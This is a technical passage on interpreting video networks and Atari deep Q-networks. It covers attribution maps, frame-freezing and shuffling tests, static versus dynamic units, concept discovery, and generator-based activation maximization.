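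Because the opening frame was fixed, they could also measure how much movement contributed by comparing each clip with its own first frame shown as a motionless video. In MT, a region known for responding to motion, the moving version raised the predicted activation by 0.61 in the model's arbitrary units. In FFA, which responds to faces, the gain was 0.14. The same comparison would work for any unit in a video classifier, and it needs no deformation fields.

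Tang and colleagues also tried BrainDiVE, a method that steers a diffusion model with gradients and had worked on still images. On video, it produced no meaningful clips, and its output scored lower than an average natural clip. They conclude that searching over prompts is more robust. But Wang and colleagues succeeded with gradients, so BrainDiVE's failure on video doesn't rule out gradient-based methods. Their method may have worked because they began close to a real clip and fine-tuned the generator for each kind of footage.

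Searching over prompts is also limited, because it can find only videos that the listed attributes can describe. For a unit that responds to a diagonal flicker or a texture with no name, the search would return the nearest describable scene. The results for brain regions are uncertain too, because nobody has yet shown the clips to people in a scanner. The reported activations are predictions, and they may reflect the model's biases as well as what the cortex responds to most strongly.

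## Finding which frames and regions a video network used

A generated clip shows what excites a unit in general, but researchers use attribution to explain why a network labelled one particular recording "juggling". Attribution estimates how much each pixel of each frame contributed to the label, producing a heat map that plays like a video.

The gradient is still the quickest method, but *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared ten attribution methods on video networks and found the gradient maps sparse and noisy. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that highlight larger connected regions. These methods differ in how finely they resolve time and in how many runs of the network they need.

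### Class-activation maps over space and time

Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, adapted class-activation mapping, an image method, to networks built on 3D convolutions. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs an activation Aⱼ(t, y, x) for each channel j at each time and position. The fully connected layer after it holds a weight wⱼ that links channel j to the class. The program ignores channels whose weight is below a threshold τ and adds up the rest:

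tube(t, y, x) = Σⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ(t, y, x), for all j with wⱼ ≥ τ

A positive threshold removes channels that count against the class. If two channels remain, with weights 2 and 0.5, a position where their activations are 0.3 and 0.4 gets the value 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The program then interpolates the small grid of these values to the size of the clip.

This takes one forward pass and doesn't require choosing a baseline or block length. Grad-CAM, a related method, replaces wⱼ with the average gradient of the class score over channel j, so it also needs a backward pass.

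The drawback of both methods is their poor resolution in time. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020), they produced only two distinct maps for a 16-frame clip, because the network, R(2+1)D, had reduced the clip to two time steps by its last convolutional layer. Interpolation turns these two maps into 16 that change smoothly, so a viewer may mistake the gradual movement of the highlighted regions for something the network computed.

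### Occlusion with blocks that span frames

On a video clip, Zeiler and Fergus's sliding rectangle becomes a block with a height, a width and a length in frames. At each position, the program replaces the pixels inside the block with a baseline, runs the network again and records how far the class score drops. It then assigns each pixel the average drop over all the blocks that covered it.

The method runs the network once for each block position. Covering a clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels with side-by-side blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and 4 frames takes 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 runs. If neighbouring blocks overlap by half in height, width and time, it takes 13 × 13 × 7 = 1,183 runs. The method needs no gradients, so it works on any network that returns a score.

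When a block covers only one frame, the network can usually get the same information from the frames before and after it, so the score barely falls even if the hidden object matters. A block that covers the whole clip avoids this problem, but the map then doesn't show when a region mattered. The block also stays in one place, so a fast ball may leave it after a few frames. Repeating the test with several block lengths shows which parts of the map depend on the length.

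The baseline matters more on video than on photographs. A grey block that appears for four frames and vanishes adds two sudden changes to the clip, and a network that responds to motion may respond to those. Blurring the region makes the changes less abrupt, but if the program blurs each frame separately, a blurred runner still crosses the picture, so blurring removes more detail than movement. To test the effect of movement, an experimenter could instead fill the block with the same region from the frame just before the block begins, which preserves the appearance and stops the motion.

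### Masks that stay smooth in time

Occlusion tests one block at a time and can miss regions that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues' method, STEP (Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation), searches for a small part of the clip that is enough to keep the score high. It uses a mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, and gives the network

M · X + (1 − M) · blur(X)

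where X is the clip. A mask value of 1 preserves the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with its blurred version.

Rewarding a high score and a small mask in the same objective works poorly, because the balance between the two is hard to control. STEP fixes the preserved share v in advance, for example at 10%, and looks for the best mask of that size. To enforce the size, the program sorts all the mask values from highest to lowest and compares them with a list rᵥ, which has the same length and contains a share v of ones followed by zeros:

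L(M, v) = ‖ sort(M) − rᵥ ‖²

With ten pixels and v = 0.2, a mask with two ones and eight zeros has no penalty. A mask with 0.2 everywhere has the same total but a penalty of 2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2² = 1.6, so the search moves toward masks that clearly preserve some pixels and drop others.

Nothing in this penalty connects one frame to the next. Without a further constraint, the masks for R(2+1)D preserved too much of the first and last frames and included scattered patches with no obvious link to the label. STEP therefore also averages the mask within a small ellipsoid that spans several frames, written M ∗ K, and applies the same penalty to the averages:

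minimize λ₁ L(M, v) + λ₂ L(M ∗ K, v′) − score

Here v′ is v adjusted for the change in size that the averaging causes. An average is close to 1 only if nearly all the mask values in that neighbourhood are close to 1, so the preserved pixels form tubes that can follow a moving object.

STEP takes far more computation than a class-activation map because every step of its search needs a forward and a backward pass, and Li and colleagues ran the search at four mask sizes in the 2021 experiments, from 5% to 20%. They added the masks together to get a graded heat map. To score a map, they started from a blank clip, put pixels back in order of importance and averaged the class probability as they did so. On UCF101-24, a 24-class subset of UCF101, the maps for R(2+1)D scored 0.761 without the ellipsoid term, 0.805 with an ellipsoid 8 frames long and 0.784 with one 14 frames long.

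They used the same insertion test to compare methods. The second dataset below, Something-Something, contains short clips of people handling objects, with labels such as "putting something onto something", so movement should matter more.

| Map for R(2+1)D | UCF101-24 | Something-Something |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.39 |

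Grad-CAM, with its two time steps, did much better than STEP on the dataset where timing should matter most. Li and colleagues suggest that the network relies on regions that continue over time, not on separate regions in certain frames. The test may also have contributed to Grad-CAM's lead, since it favours maps that restore large connected pieces. Li and colleagues had already rejected the opposite test, which deletes the most important pixels first, because it rated random maps above Grad-CAM. Small scattered holes apparently disrupt the network wherever they fall.

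Li and colleagues tested timing more directly in their 2020 experiments. They joined clips of kitchen actions to neighbouring background footage and counted how often the frame with the highest importance fell within the action. On R(2+1)D, the masks without temporal smoothing succeeded in 34% of cases and STEP in 47%. Masks that were simply blurred over time reached 46%, so the ellipsoid added little on this test. On a recurrent network, which reads the frames one after another, STEP reached 49%, while excitation backprop, a method adapted for such networks, reached 57%.

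### Scaling the colours

All of these methods produce raw numbers, and a program has to convert them to colours. It can divide by the highest value in each frame or by the highest value in the whole clip. The choice seems minor, but it can reverse what the viewer concludes. In this invented example, frame 3 shows an empty wall and frame 9 shows a person throwing a ball:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
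|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 3, raw importance | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Frame 9, raw importance | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Frame 3, scaled per frame | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Frame 9, scaled per frame | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Frame 3, scaled over the clip | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Frame 9, scaled over the clip | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Scaling each frame separately gives the wall a spot as bright as the throw and makes frame 3 brighter on average (0.67 against 0.46), although its peak raw importance is about a fortieth as large. Scaling over the whole clip leaves the wall dark, but a single extreme value can then dim everything else, so it helps to plot each frame's total importance as a curve beside the video.

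An attribution method can have the same problem before its results are coloured. Li and colleagues tried a variant that preserved an equal share of every frame. On the recurrent network, it located people in UCF101-24 slightly more often than STEP (53.2% against 52.7%), but it could not rank frames, and they left it out of the timing test.

### Why a heat map doesn't show that motion mattered

A heat map for a juggling clip will probably follow the balls, even if the network classifies each frame separately and averages the results, because the balls are the evidence for juggling in every frame. A heat map that follows the balls therefore doesn't show that the network used their motion.

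Stergiou and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their maps, which they took to demonstrate that movement strongly influences 3D convolutions. On clips of someone stirring, they compared a network that applies 2D convolutions to separate frames with one that uses 3D convolutions. The 2D network's map was active in every frame, while the 3D network's map was active mainly in frames with movement. But the networks also differed in design and pretraining data, and a frame-by-frame network's map can change over time too, for instance when the spoon becomes visible. In another clip, the map stayed active where a door had been after the door left the picture. They linked this activity to the area of the motion, but coarse timing and interpolation could produce the same effect.

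Occlusion and STEP also can't separate the effect of appearance from that of movement, because hiding a hand removes both. The maps can still give reason to suspect that a network relies on the background. On some UCF101-24 clips, the small region that STEP preserved was a background object, such as the backboard in a basketball clip, rather than the player.

### Freezing, shuffling and reversing the clip

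To find out whether a network uses motion, an experimenter has to change the motion and leave the appearance alone. There are three simple ways to do it:

| Alteration | What stays | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one frame | the appearance of that frame | all movement, and the content of the other frames |
| Shuffle the frames | the content of every frame | the order of events and smooth movement |
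| Reverse the clip | every frame, and smooth movement | the original direction of events |

Reversing the frame order is a useful test for pairs of classes such as "moving something from left to right" and "moving something from right to left". A network that uses direction should switch labels, while one that responds only to the amount of movement should give similar scores for both orders.

Suppose that a network gives the correct class a score of 0.80 on an intact clip, 0.78 when the frames are in random order and 0.76 when one frame fills the whole clip. Shuffling the frames lowers the score by 0.02, and replacing them all with one frame lowers it by another 0.02, so a still image is enough for 95% of the score. If the heat map for this clip follows a pair of moving hands, the network is probably recognizing the hands and what they hold. One clip is weak evidence, so the experimenter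 would average over many clips and several random orders. They would also compare logits, because a probability close to 1 may barely move even when the evidence changes a lot.

A score of 0.30 with one repeated frame would be harder to interpret. The network may need motion, or it may be failing because it was never trained on clips of 16 identical frames. Shuffled clips have the same problem, since no training clip jumps at every frame. A small drop in score is easier to interpret but still isn't conclusive, because shuffled frames can resemble frantic movement, which might raise the score for a class such as dancing and hide a loss of real evidence.

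### Putting plausible motion back

Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues designed *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018) around this objection. They tested C3D, which takes 16 frames, on UCF101 and Kinetics. Repeating a single frame lowered its accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. Taken at face value, these drops mean that motion contributed about 25 and 15 percentage points of accuracy.

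They then trained a generator to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip that produced the same internal activations in C3D as the original video. The training didn't use class labels. At test time the generator received only the still frame, so it had to guess any movement from the frame's appearance. The generator alone recovered about 16 points on UCF101 and 6 on Kinetics. Training it to predict the missing pixels instead of matching C3D's activations worked much less well.

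Repeating a single frame can also fail because the frame is uninformative. For example, the middle of one Kinetics ice skating clip shows an empty scene. Huang and colleagues therefore made a clip from each of several candidate frames and used the one on which C3D was most confident. This selection considers each frame separately, so it adds no information about frame order. It recovered another 4 points on each dataset.

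With both corrections, the gap shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. For about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes, accuracy came within one point of the original. Accuracy depended least on the clip's own motion for walking a dog and playing paintball, and most for push-ups (UCF101) and juggling (Kinetics). Using four frames instead of one brought accuracy close to the original on both datasets.

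Huang and colleagues call these gaps upper bounds on the effect of motion. The bounds apply only to the particular motion in each clip, so they don't show that C3D ignores motion. The network could depend heavily on movement and still work with the typical movement that the generator supplies for a person holding juggling balls. The frame selector also gives the altered clips an advantage, because it keeps the most confident of several C3D predictions, while the original clip gets only one. When the researchers let the selector use the correct label and keep any frame that produced it, accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than on the original videos. They could see nothing special in the winning frames and thought the effect might be related to adversarial examples.

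### Measuring static and dynamic units

Accuracy shows what a network's output depends on, but a network might represent motion internally and make little use of it. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured static and dynamic information in the hidden channels. They call information static if a single frame contains it and dynamic if it requires several frames.

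The researchers made two kinds of clip pair. The clips in a dynamic pair have the same movement, but an image-stylization program has given them different colours and textures. The clips in a static pair have the same style and the same frames, but in a different order. For every channel, they computed the average activation on each clip, then correlated the averages for the two clips in a pair across the dataset. The activations of a channel that responds to red jerseys should correlate strongly over static pairs and weakly over dynamic ones.

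For a whole layer, they combined the correlations into one value S for static pairs and one for dynamic pairs, added a reference value of 1 for identical clips, and converted the three into shares with a softmax:

share of factor F = exp(S_F) / [ exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1) ]

These are the shares in the last layer for two networks, one that samples frames slowly and one that samples them fast:

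| Training data | Slow network: dynamic / static | Fast network: dynamic / static |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4% / 38.4% | 27.3% / 30.9% |
| Diving48 | 23.1% / 34.0% | 23.8% / 27.3% |
| Something-Something | 28.2% / 30.7% | 31.6% / 21.9% |

The softmax squeezes these percentages into a narrow range, so they should be read with care, though Kowal and colleagues describe them as shares of the units. A layer with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would still get a dynamic share of 16%, and its static share would be only 42%. The slow network's shares on Kinetics, 38% static and 21% dynamic, correspond to correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic ones, a much larger difference than the shares suggest.

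Kowal and colleagues also classified single channels, with a correlation cutoff of 0.5. In single-stream networks other than the fast one, the channels just before the output were mostly static or joint, meaning they passed the cutoff for both kinds of pair. The same was true of the transformers. I3D, which uses 3D convolutions, had about the same dynamic share as C2D, its counterpart with 2D convolutions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 3D convolutions make a network rely on motion. Channels that were only dynamic appeared in the fast network and in the fast branch of SlowFast, a network that processes the clip at two frame rates. In a four-frame version of SlowFast, connections from the fast branch raised the slow branch's dynamic share from 21.6% to 24.2%.

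The two kinds of pair differ in how severely the clips are altered, which complicates the comparison. Stylization changes colour and texture but keeps outlines and poses, so a channel that responds to a static pose can count as dynamic. The static bias would then be stronger than measured. But stylization may disturb the network more than shuffling does, which would lower the dynamic correlations for reasons unrelated to motion.

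The training data made a clear difference. Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive, and its makers designed it so that single frames would not be enough to tell them apart, but both networks had low dynamic shares on it. To check this, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested new networks on shuffled clips, which avoids the objection that such clips are unfamiliar to networks trained on normal ones. Accuracy fell only a little on Diving48 and Kinetics, and more on Something-Something. Retraining shows how well a network can do on a dataset without frame order, but a network trained on normal clips may still use the order when it is available.

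Other researchers have tried to choose better test material. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2021) used shuffling to find the action classes for which time matters. In the 2019 preprint, the ranking of video models changed when the comparison used only those classes. *Video Time* (Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek, 2018) tested networks on three tasks that depend on time, which avoids having to remove motion from a clip. For models that combine video and language, *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger baseline limited to what a model can understand from single images. A video model has to beat this baseline before its accuracy counts as evidence that it uses time.

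Temporal information may be impossible to separate completely from static information. *VITATECS* (2023), a test set for video-language models, starts from that premise and divides temporal information into six aspects, including direction, intensity and sequence, which depend on static information to different degrees. A single score for "motion" combines all six aspects.

### Concepts inside video transformers

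*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) derives its categories from the network's activations, rather than having the experimenter choose them beforehand, as with static and dynamic. Its method, VTCD, examines each of the transformer's attention heads, the parallel units that pass information between patches.

The program runs 30 videos through the network and divides each video into about a dozen tubelets, which are connected regions of space and time with similar activations. It then clusters the tubelets from all the videos and treats each cluster as a concept. For example, one concept might consist of tubelets that cover different containers in many clips.

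VTCD measures a concept's importance by masking concepts and recording how much the network's performance drops. Masking one concept at a time has little effect on a transformer, because other heads carry similar information. So VTCD masks large random sets of concepts across all layers, repeats this at least 4,000 times, and averages the results for each concept.

Kowal and colleagues analysed four transformers, including two versions of VideoMAE: one trained to classify actions, and one trained on the same videos without labels. Concepts in early layers mostly marked positions in space and time. Those in middle layers followed individual objects, and some in later layers corresponded to events. For the action "dropping something into something", the most important concept in the action classifier covered the object until its release, then the object and the container together. In every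 model except InternVideo, which was trained mainly on still images, a concept marked the container before the object fell.

Some of these concepts can be checked against known answers, because one of the models tracks objects that pass behind or into others, and its dataset records where each object is. The best VTCD concept overlapped with the true containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for the output the model was trained to produce. For the tracked objects, the overlap was only 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the model's output.

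Kowal and colleagues also used the importance scores to decide which of VideoMAE's heads to remove for six classes involving spills. Removing the least important third raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. The removed heads may still be useful for the other 168 classes.

The evidence that all four networks share concepts is weaker than it first appears. The researchers found 40 groups of four matching concepts, one from each network, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible groups. But they selected only groups with an overlap above 15%, so their average was guaranteed to be far above 0.6%. The method also has difficulty with concepts that aren't confined to one region, such as camera movement, which affects the whole frame.

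Neither a heat map nor a concept that follows an object shows that the model tracks the object over time, because the model could find it in each frame by its appearance. Marking a container before the object enters it is more suggestive, but a hand holding a ball above a cup is also recognizable in a still image. Checking whether the concept still appears when the clip is frozen or shuffled would help to determine whether the model relies on more than single frames.

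### Sparse autoencoders and current models

Recent work on hidden features often uses sparse autoencoders in place of clustering. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the training objective for image transformers. For an activation vector x with features f(x), training minimizes

‖ x − x̂ ‖² + λ S(f(x))

where x̂ is the reconstruction and S adds up the sizes of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. In a video transformer, each activation vector belongs to a small block of space and time, so the strength of one feature across all the blocks forms a heat map for that feature.

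Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to video, as in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies how well people can interpret the features of vision models, which is still a research question. The frozen-frame test applies directly to these features. If a feature has a strength of 3.0 on a clip of a rolling ball and 2.9 when one frame fills the clip, it probably represents the ball. If the strength falls to 0.2, the feature more likely represents rolling, though the same objection about unfamiliar clips applies.

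Studies from 2018 and 2022 provide good evidence of static bias in the networks they tested, mostly action classifiers trained on Kinetics or UCF101. It is uncertain whether current models such as V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video by predicting hidden parts, have the same bias. The older percentages aren't enough to tell, because they changed with the training data even when the architecture stayed the same. *Video Understanding by Design*, a 2025 survey, likewise argues that dataset characteristics have driven the development of video models.

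Tang and colleagues' comparison of moving and frozen clips is indirect evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents movement, since they used its activations to make their predictions for the motion region MT. The result shows that the activations contain information about motion, but not what proportion of units carry it. A classifier built on the model could still rely mainly on appearance.

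## Generating game states that a deep Q-network responds to

A deep Q-network, like a video network, takes several frames at once. A video network's class score measures how well a clip fits a label, so an input generated for "juggling" should show juggling. A deep Q-network instead outputs Q-values, and the Q-value for "left" estimates how much reward will follow a move to the left. Maximizing it may produce a state in which the agent will soon get a lot of reward whatever it does, with nothing on the screen that makes left better than right.

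### Choosing a target

The problem is easier to see after splitting the Q-value into two parts, as Wang, Schaul and colleagues did in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015):

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the sum of V(s), the value of the state, and A(s, a), the advantage, which is how much better or worse action a is than what the agent would normally do there. One version of the DQN computes V and A separately, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters. In the racing game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. Activation maximization on Q(s, left) looks for a state that increases the sum, so it can succeed by raising V alone.

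V can usually increase more, because an agent can often undo a wrong move. Suppose a reward of 10 lies somewhere to the left. Stepping right and then back delays the reward by two steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, this multiplies the Q-value by 0.95², a drop of just under 10%. Moving the reward from far away to right beside the agent can raise the Q-value from almost nothing to 10. The choice of action matters as much as the state only where a wrong move is fatal or loses a lot of reward.

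Here are invented Q-values for three states of a game:

| | Points nearby, no danger | Enemy closing in from the right | About to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Q(right) | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Q(stay) | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Q(left) minus the best alternative | −0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

A search that maximizes Q(left) picks the first state, where the agent wouldn't move left, while one that maximizes the margin of Q(left) over the best alternative picks the second, which contains a reason to move left. The advantage A(s, left) is a poor target for an agent that always takes the best action, because V then equals the highest Q-value and the advantage is zero wherever left is best, whether left leads by 2.5 or by 0.001.

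Comparing actions costs nothing extra, because a DQN computes all its Q-values in a single forward pass, a design introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). In the standard network, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations h(s) in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. Subtracting one from another gives

Q(s, left) − Q(s, right) = (w_left − w_right) · h(s) + constant

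where w_left and w_right are the two lists of weights. The difference between two actions is therefore a direction in the activation space of the last hidden layer, and an experimenter can visualize it like any other unit.

The difference Q(left) − Q(right) can grow because Q(left) rises or because Q(right) falls. The generated state may therefore show a prize on the left or a deadly enemy on the right, both of which are reasons to move left. Printing the two Q-values beside the picture lets the viewer distinguish these cases.

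Hidden units in earlier layers are another option. They aren't tied to an action, so they can show what the network detects on the screen, such as a ball or an enemy. The experimenter then has to work out separately how the later layers use that information.

### Filters and patches in the Atari Model Zoo

Before generating any inputs, Such and colleagues examined real ones and the weights of the first layer, which act directly on the screen. Each first-layer filter has separate weights for each of the four frames in the stack. In the DQN, its variants Rainbow and Ape-X, and A2C, which learns a policy directly, the weights were larger on average for the present frame than for the earlier ones. Networks trained by evolution, which mutates the weights at random and keeps the best results, did not show this difference. The researchers suggest that the present frame has more influence on the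 gradients that come from reward.

To check whether these weights relate to behaviour, the researchers ranked 55 games by the ratio of past to present weights in the DQN. An earlier study had used information theory to identify eight games in which a DQN relies on memory. Those eight included three of the top four games in the new ranking and six of the top twelve.

The network may still respond to motion even though it puts smaller weights on past frames. For example, a filter could multiply a pixel by 1 in the present frame and by −0.5 in the previous one. A pixel that stays white, with a value of 1, gives 0.5. A pixel that has just turned white gives 1, and one that has just turned black gives −0.5, which the activation function sets to zero. The filter therefore distinguishes a white object arriving at the pixel from one leaving it.

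Such and colleagues also built a patch finder, which searches recorded games for the image patches that most excite a convolutional filter. They used it on Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. One unit in the third layer of an Ape-X agent had seemed to follow the submarine in a video of the activations, and the patches that excited this unit most did contain the submarine.

The patches also showed how two first-layer filters in a Rainbow agent behave. One always peaked at the same place on the screen, which might give later layers a fixed point for locating other objects. The other responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter, which blinks when oxygen is low. Blinking is visible only across frames, so this filter uses the stacked frames.

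### Direct attempts to generate inputs

To generate synthetic inputs, the researchers started from four frames of noise and optimized them together. Most runs used only jitter. Some added total variation and an L1 penalty, which pushes pixels toward zero unless they help excite the unit.

The inputs generated for hidden units were partly recognizable. Those for the first layer resembled edges. In the third layer, the inputs for Seaquest contained object-like shapes, some of them blinking, and those for Pong contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects. One unit in the fully connected layer of a Rainbow agent seemed to respond to the lanes in Freeway, a game where the player crosses a busy road.

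Some of these generated inputs would have been hard to interpret without the patches. The input for one Rainbow unit contained blinking shapes, and the patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode for lack of oxygen. The input for another unit had no clear meaning, but the patches showed a submarine near the surface of the water.

The picture generated for Rainbow's first output unit in Seaquest seemed to show the location of the submarine and the seabed. But neither maximizing nor minimizing the DQN's Q-values produced an interpretable picture.

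A Q-value in the DQN is an average return, while Rainbow predicts the probability of each of many possible returns. Such and colleagues point out that maximizing Rainbow's first output in effect maximizes the probability of a low reward. Minimizing a Q-value comes closer to this, but many different changes in the likely returns can lower an average, and the Rainbow unit represents only one outcome. Such and colleagues also compared only one representative run of each algorithm.

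An experimenter could compare the two kinds of target within one Rainbow network. Its Q-value is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. If returns of 0, 5 and 10 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the Q-value is 5.5. If maximizing this average produced an unrecognizable picture but maximizing the same network's low-reward output still produced a picture of a submarine, the choice of target would explain more than any difference between the agents.

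Rupprecht and colleagues tried several remedies on a DQN without success, including total variation, Gaussian blur, jitter, rotation, scaling, cropping and a method that smooths the gradient. They concluded that the network's features aren't complex enough to reconstruct a typical frame. Their conclusion fits with a DQN learning only to predict reward, but it fits less well with Rainbow's submarine and seabed, because Rainbow has the same convolutional layers and plays the same games.

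Their agents had trained for only two million steps, which might have left the features undeveloped. But the finished DQN from the Zoo gave equally unreadable pictures for its Q-values, so short training can't be the only cause. The researchers who studied the CoinRun agent blame a lack of variety in training. Several explanations are therefore possible, and different experiments would support each of them:

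| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network has learned too little about the screen | Train the same layers to classify small grey photographs, then repeat the search | Only the classifier gives recognizable pictures |
| Q-values are a poor target | Generate inputs for Q-values, action differences and hidden units in one agent | Some targets work and others fail |
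| The game is too uniform | Train agents on increasingly varied versions of one game | Pictures improve with variety |
| The regularizers suit photographs, not games | Replace them with a generator trained on game screens | Pictures improve with no change to the agent |

The causes can also combine, since a network may have learned so little because the game is uniform. Rupprecht and colleagues ran the last experiment, and the pictures improved. This doesn't rule out the other causes, because a generator produces a realistic screen even for an agent that has learned very little.

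### A generator trained with the agent's help

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the generative prior for image classifiers, and Such and colleagues suggested trying one on Atari frames. Rupprecht and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder f describes a game state s by the means and standard deviations of 100 numbers. The decoder g draws numbers using those means and standard deviations and turns them back into a picture, ŝ.

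The training data were 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, during which it took a random action 10% of the time. Training took about four hours on one graphics card and minimized a loss with three parts:

L(s) = L_p(s) + η L_a(s) + λ KL( f(s), N(0, I) )

with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. The weights of the agent stay fixed throughout.

The first part, L_p, compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, and gives more weight to pixels that affect the agent:

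L_p(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)², with wᵢ = |∂π/∂sᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π/∂sⱼ|

Here π is the agent's output, and wᵢ is pixel i's share of the total saliency. The researchers computed the saliency with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that gives sharper maps, and blurred it slightly. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

These weights keep the autoencoder from neglecting small objects such as a ball. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If the ball covers four of them and the reconstruction leaves it out, with an error of 1 at each pixel, the squared errors add up to 4. An error of only 0.03 at each of the other 7,052 pixels adds up to about 6.3, so an ordinary autoencoder can reduce its loss more by removing these small background errors than by drawing the ball. If the ball's pixels carry half of the total saliency, leaving out the ball adds 0.5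 to the weighted loss, while the background errors add about 0.0005.

The second part, L_a, runs the agent on both versions of the frame and compares its outputs:

L_a(s) = ‖ A(s) − A(ŝ) ‖²

For a DQN, A(s) is the list of Q-values, not the advantage defined above. A reconstruction that looks right but changes the Q-values gets a penalty.

The last part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's description and a standard normal distribution. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

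½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

This is zero for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 for μ = 3 and σ = 1. Training keeps the codes close to the standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution should decode into something like a game screen.

After training, the generator's weights are fixed too, and the search changes only the code x, which again consists of means and standard deviations. It minimizes

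E(x) = T( A(g(x)) ) + α KL( x, N(0, I) )

Each step decodes x into a screen, runs the agent on the screen, computes the target T from the agent's outputs, and backpropagates the gradient through the agent and the decoder to x. The penalty keeps x in the region the decoder was trained on. Increasing α makes the screens more typical but limits how extreme the agent's responses can be.

### Soft maxima, soft minima and their signs

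Rupprecht and colleagues were looking for states that matter to the agent, so several of their targets combine all the Q-values q₁, …, qₘ. The first is a soft maximum, an average that gives the most weight to the largest values:

T⁻(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βqₖ)

The soft minimum follows by changing the signs, and the spread is the difference between the two:

T⁺(q) = −T⁻(−q)

T±(q) = T⁻(q) − T⁺(q)

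For q = (1, 2, 4) and β = 1, the weights in the soft maximum are e, e² and e⁴, or about 2.72, 7.39 and 54.60. The weighted sum is 235.89 and the weights add up to 64.71, so T⁻ is about 3.65. The soft minimum uses the weights e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴ and is about 1.36, which makes the spread 2.28. The true maximum, minimum and spread are 4, 1 and 3. With β = 5, the soft versions are within 0.01 of these values. The soft versions are useful because every action contributes to the gradient, so the search doesn't jump when a different action has the highest value.

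The signs need care. The 2019 preprint says that gradient descent optimizes E, and descent makes a target smaller. This suits some of the targets as the preprint defines them, but the rest have to grow to produce the states that the researchers want:

| Target | Definition | States wanted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, e.g. left | −Q(left) | Moving left has a high value | minimize |
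| T⁻ | soft maximum | Even the best action has a low value | minimize |
| T⁺ | soft minimum | Even the worst action has a high value | maximize |
| T± | soft maximum − soft minimum | One action is much better than another | maximize |
| S⁺ | sum of all Q-values | A random action has a high value | maximize |
| S⁻ | −(sum of all Q-values) | A random action has a low value | maximize |

Minimizing T± as written would produce states in which every action is equally good. Putting a minus sign in front of each target marked "maximize" and keeping the descent would fix this. Switching the whole search to ascent would not, because it would also maximize the penalty and push x away from realistic codes. The published pictures mostly match the written descriptions, so the mistake is probably in the preprint's notation and not in the experiments.

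Searching with T± finds states in which the choice of action matters. In the game Name This Game, the search produced a diver close to the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a fighter with little health left and enemies on both sides. A viewer can guess why the choice matters in each picture, but needs the individual Q-values to know which action the agent would choose, because T± doesn't indicate which action is best.

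### How well the generator preserves the game

To find out whether the generator keeps what the agent needs, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play while seeing only reconstructed frames. The scores are averages over 20 runs:

| Frames given to the agent | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructed, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructed, saliency-weighted loss only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
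| Reconstructed, full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning to losing when it played on the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions, as one would expect if they left out the ball. Weighting by saliency recovered 12 of the lost points, and comparing the agent's outputs recovered the remaining 10. In Q*bert, the full method scored only 5 points more than the ordinary autoencoder and reached less than half of the original score. States generated for Q*bert may therefore lack something that the agent relies on.

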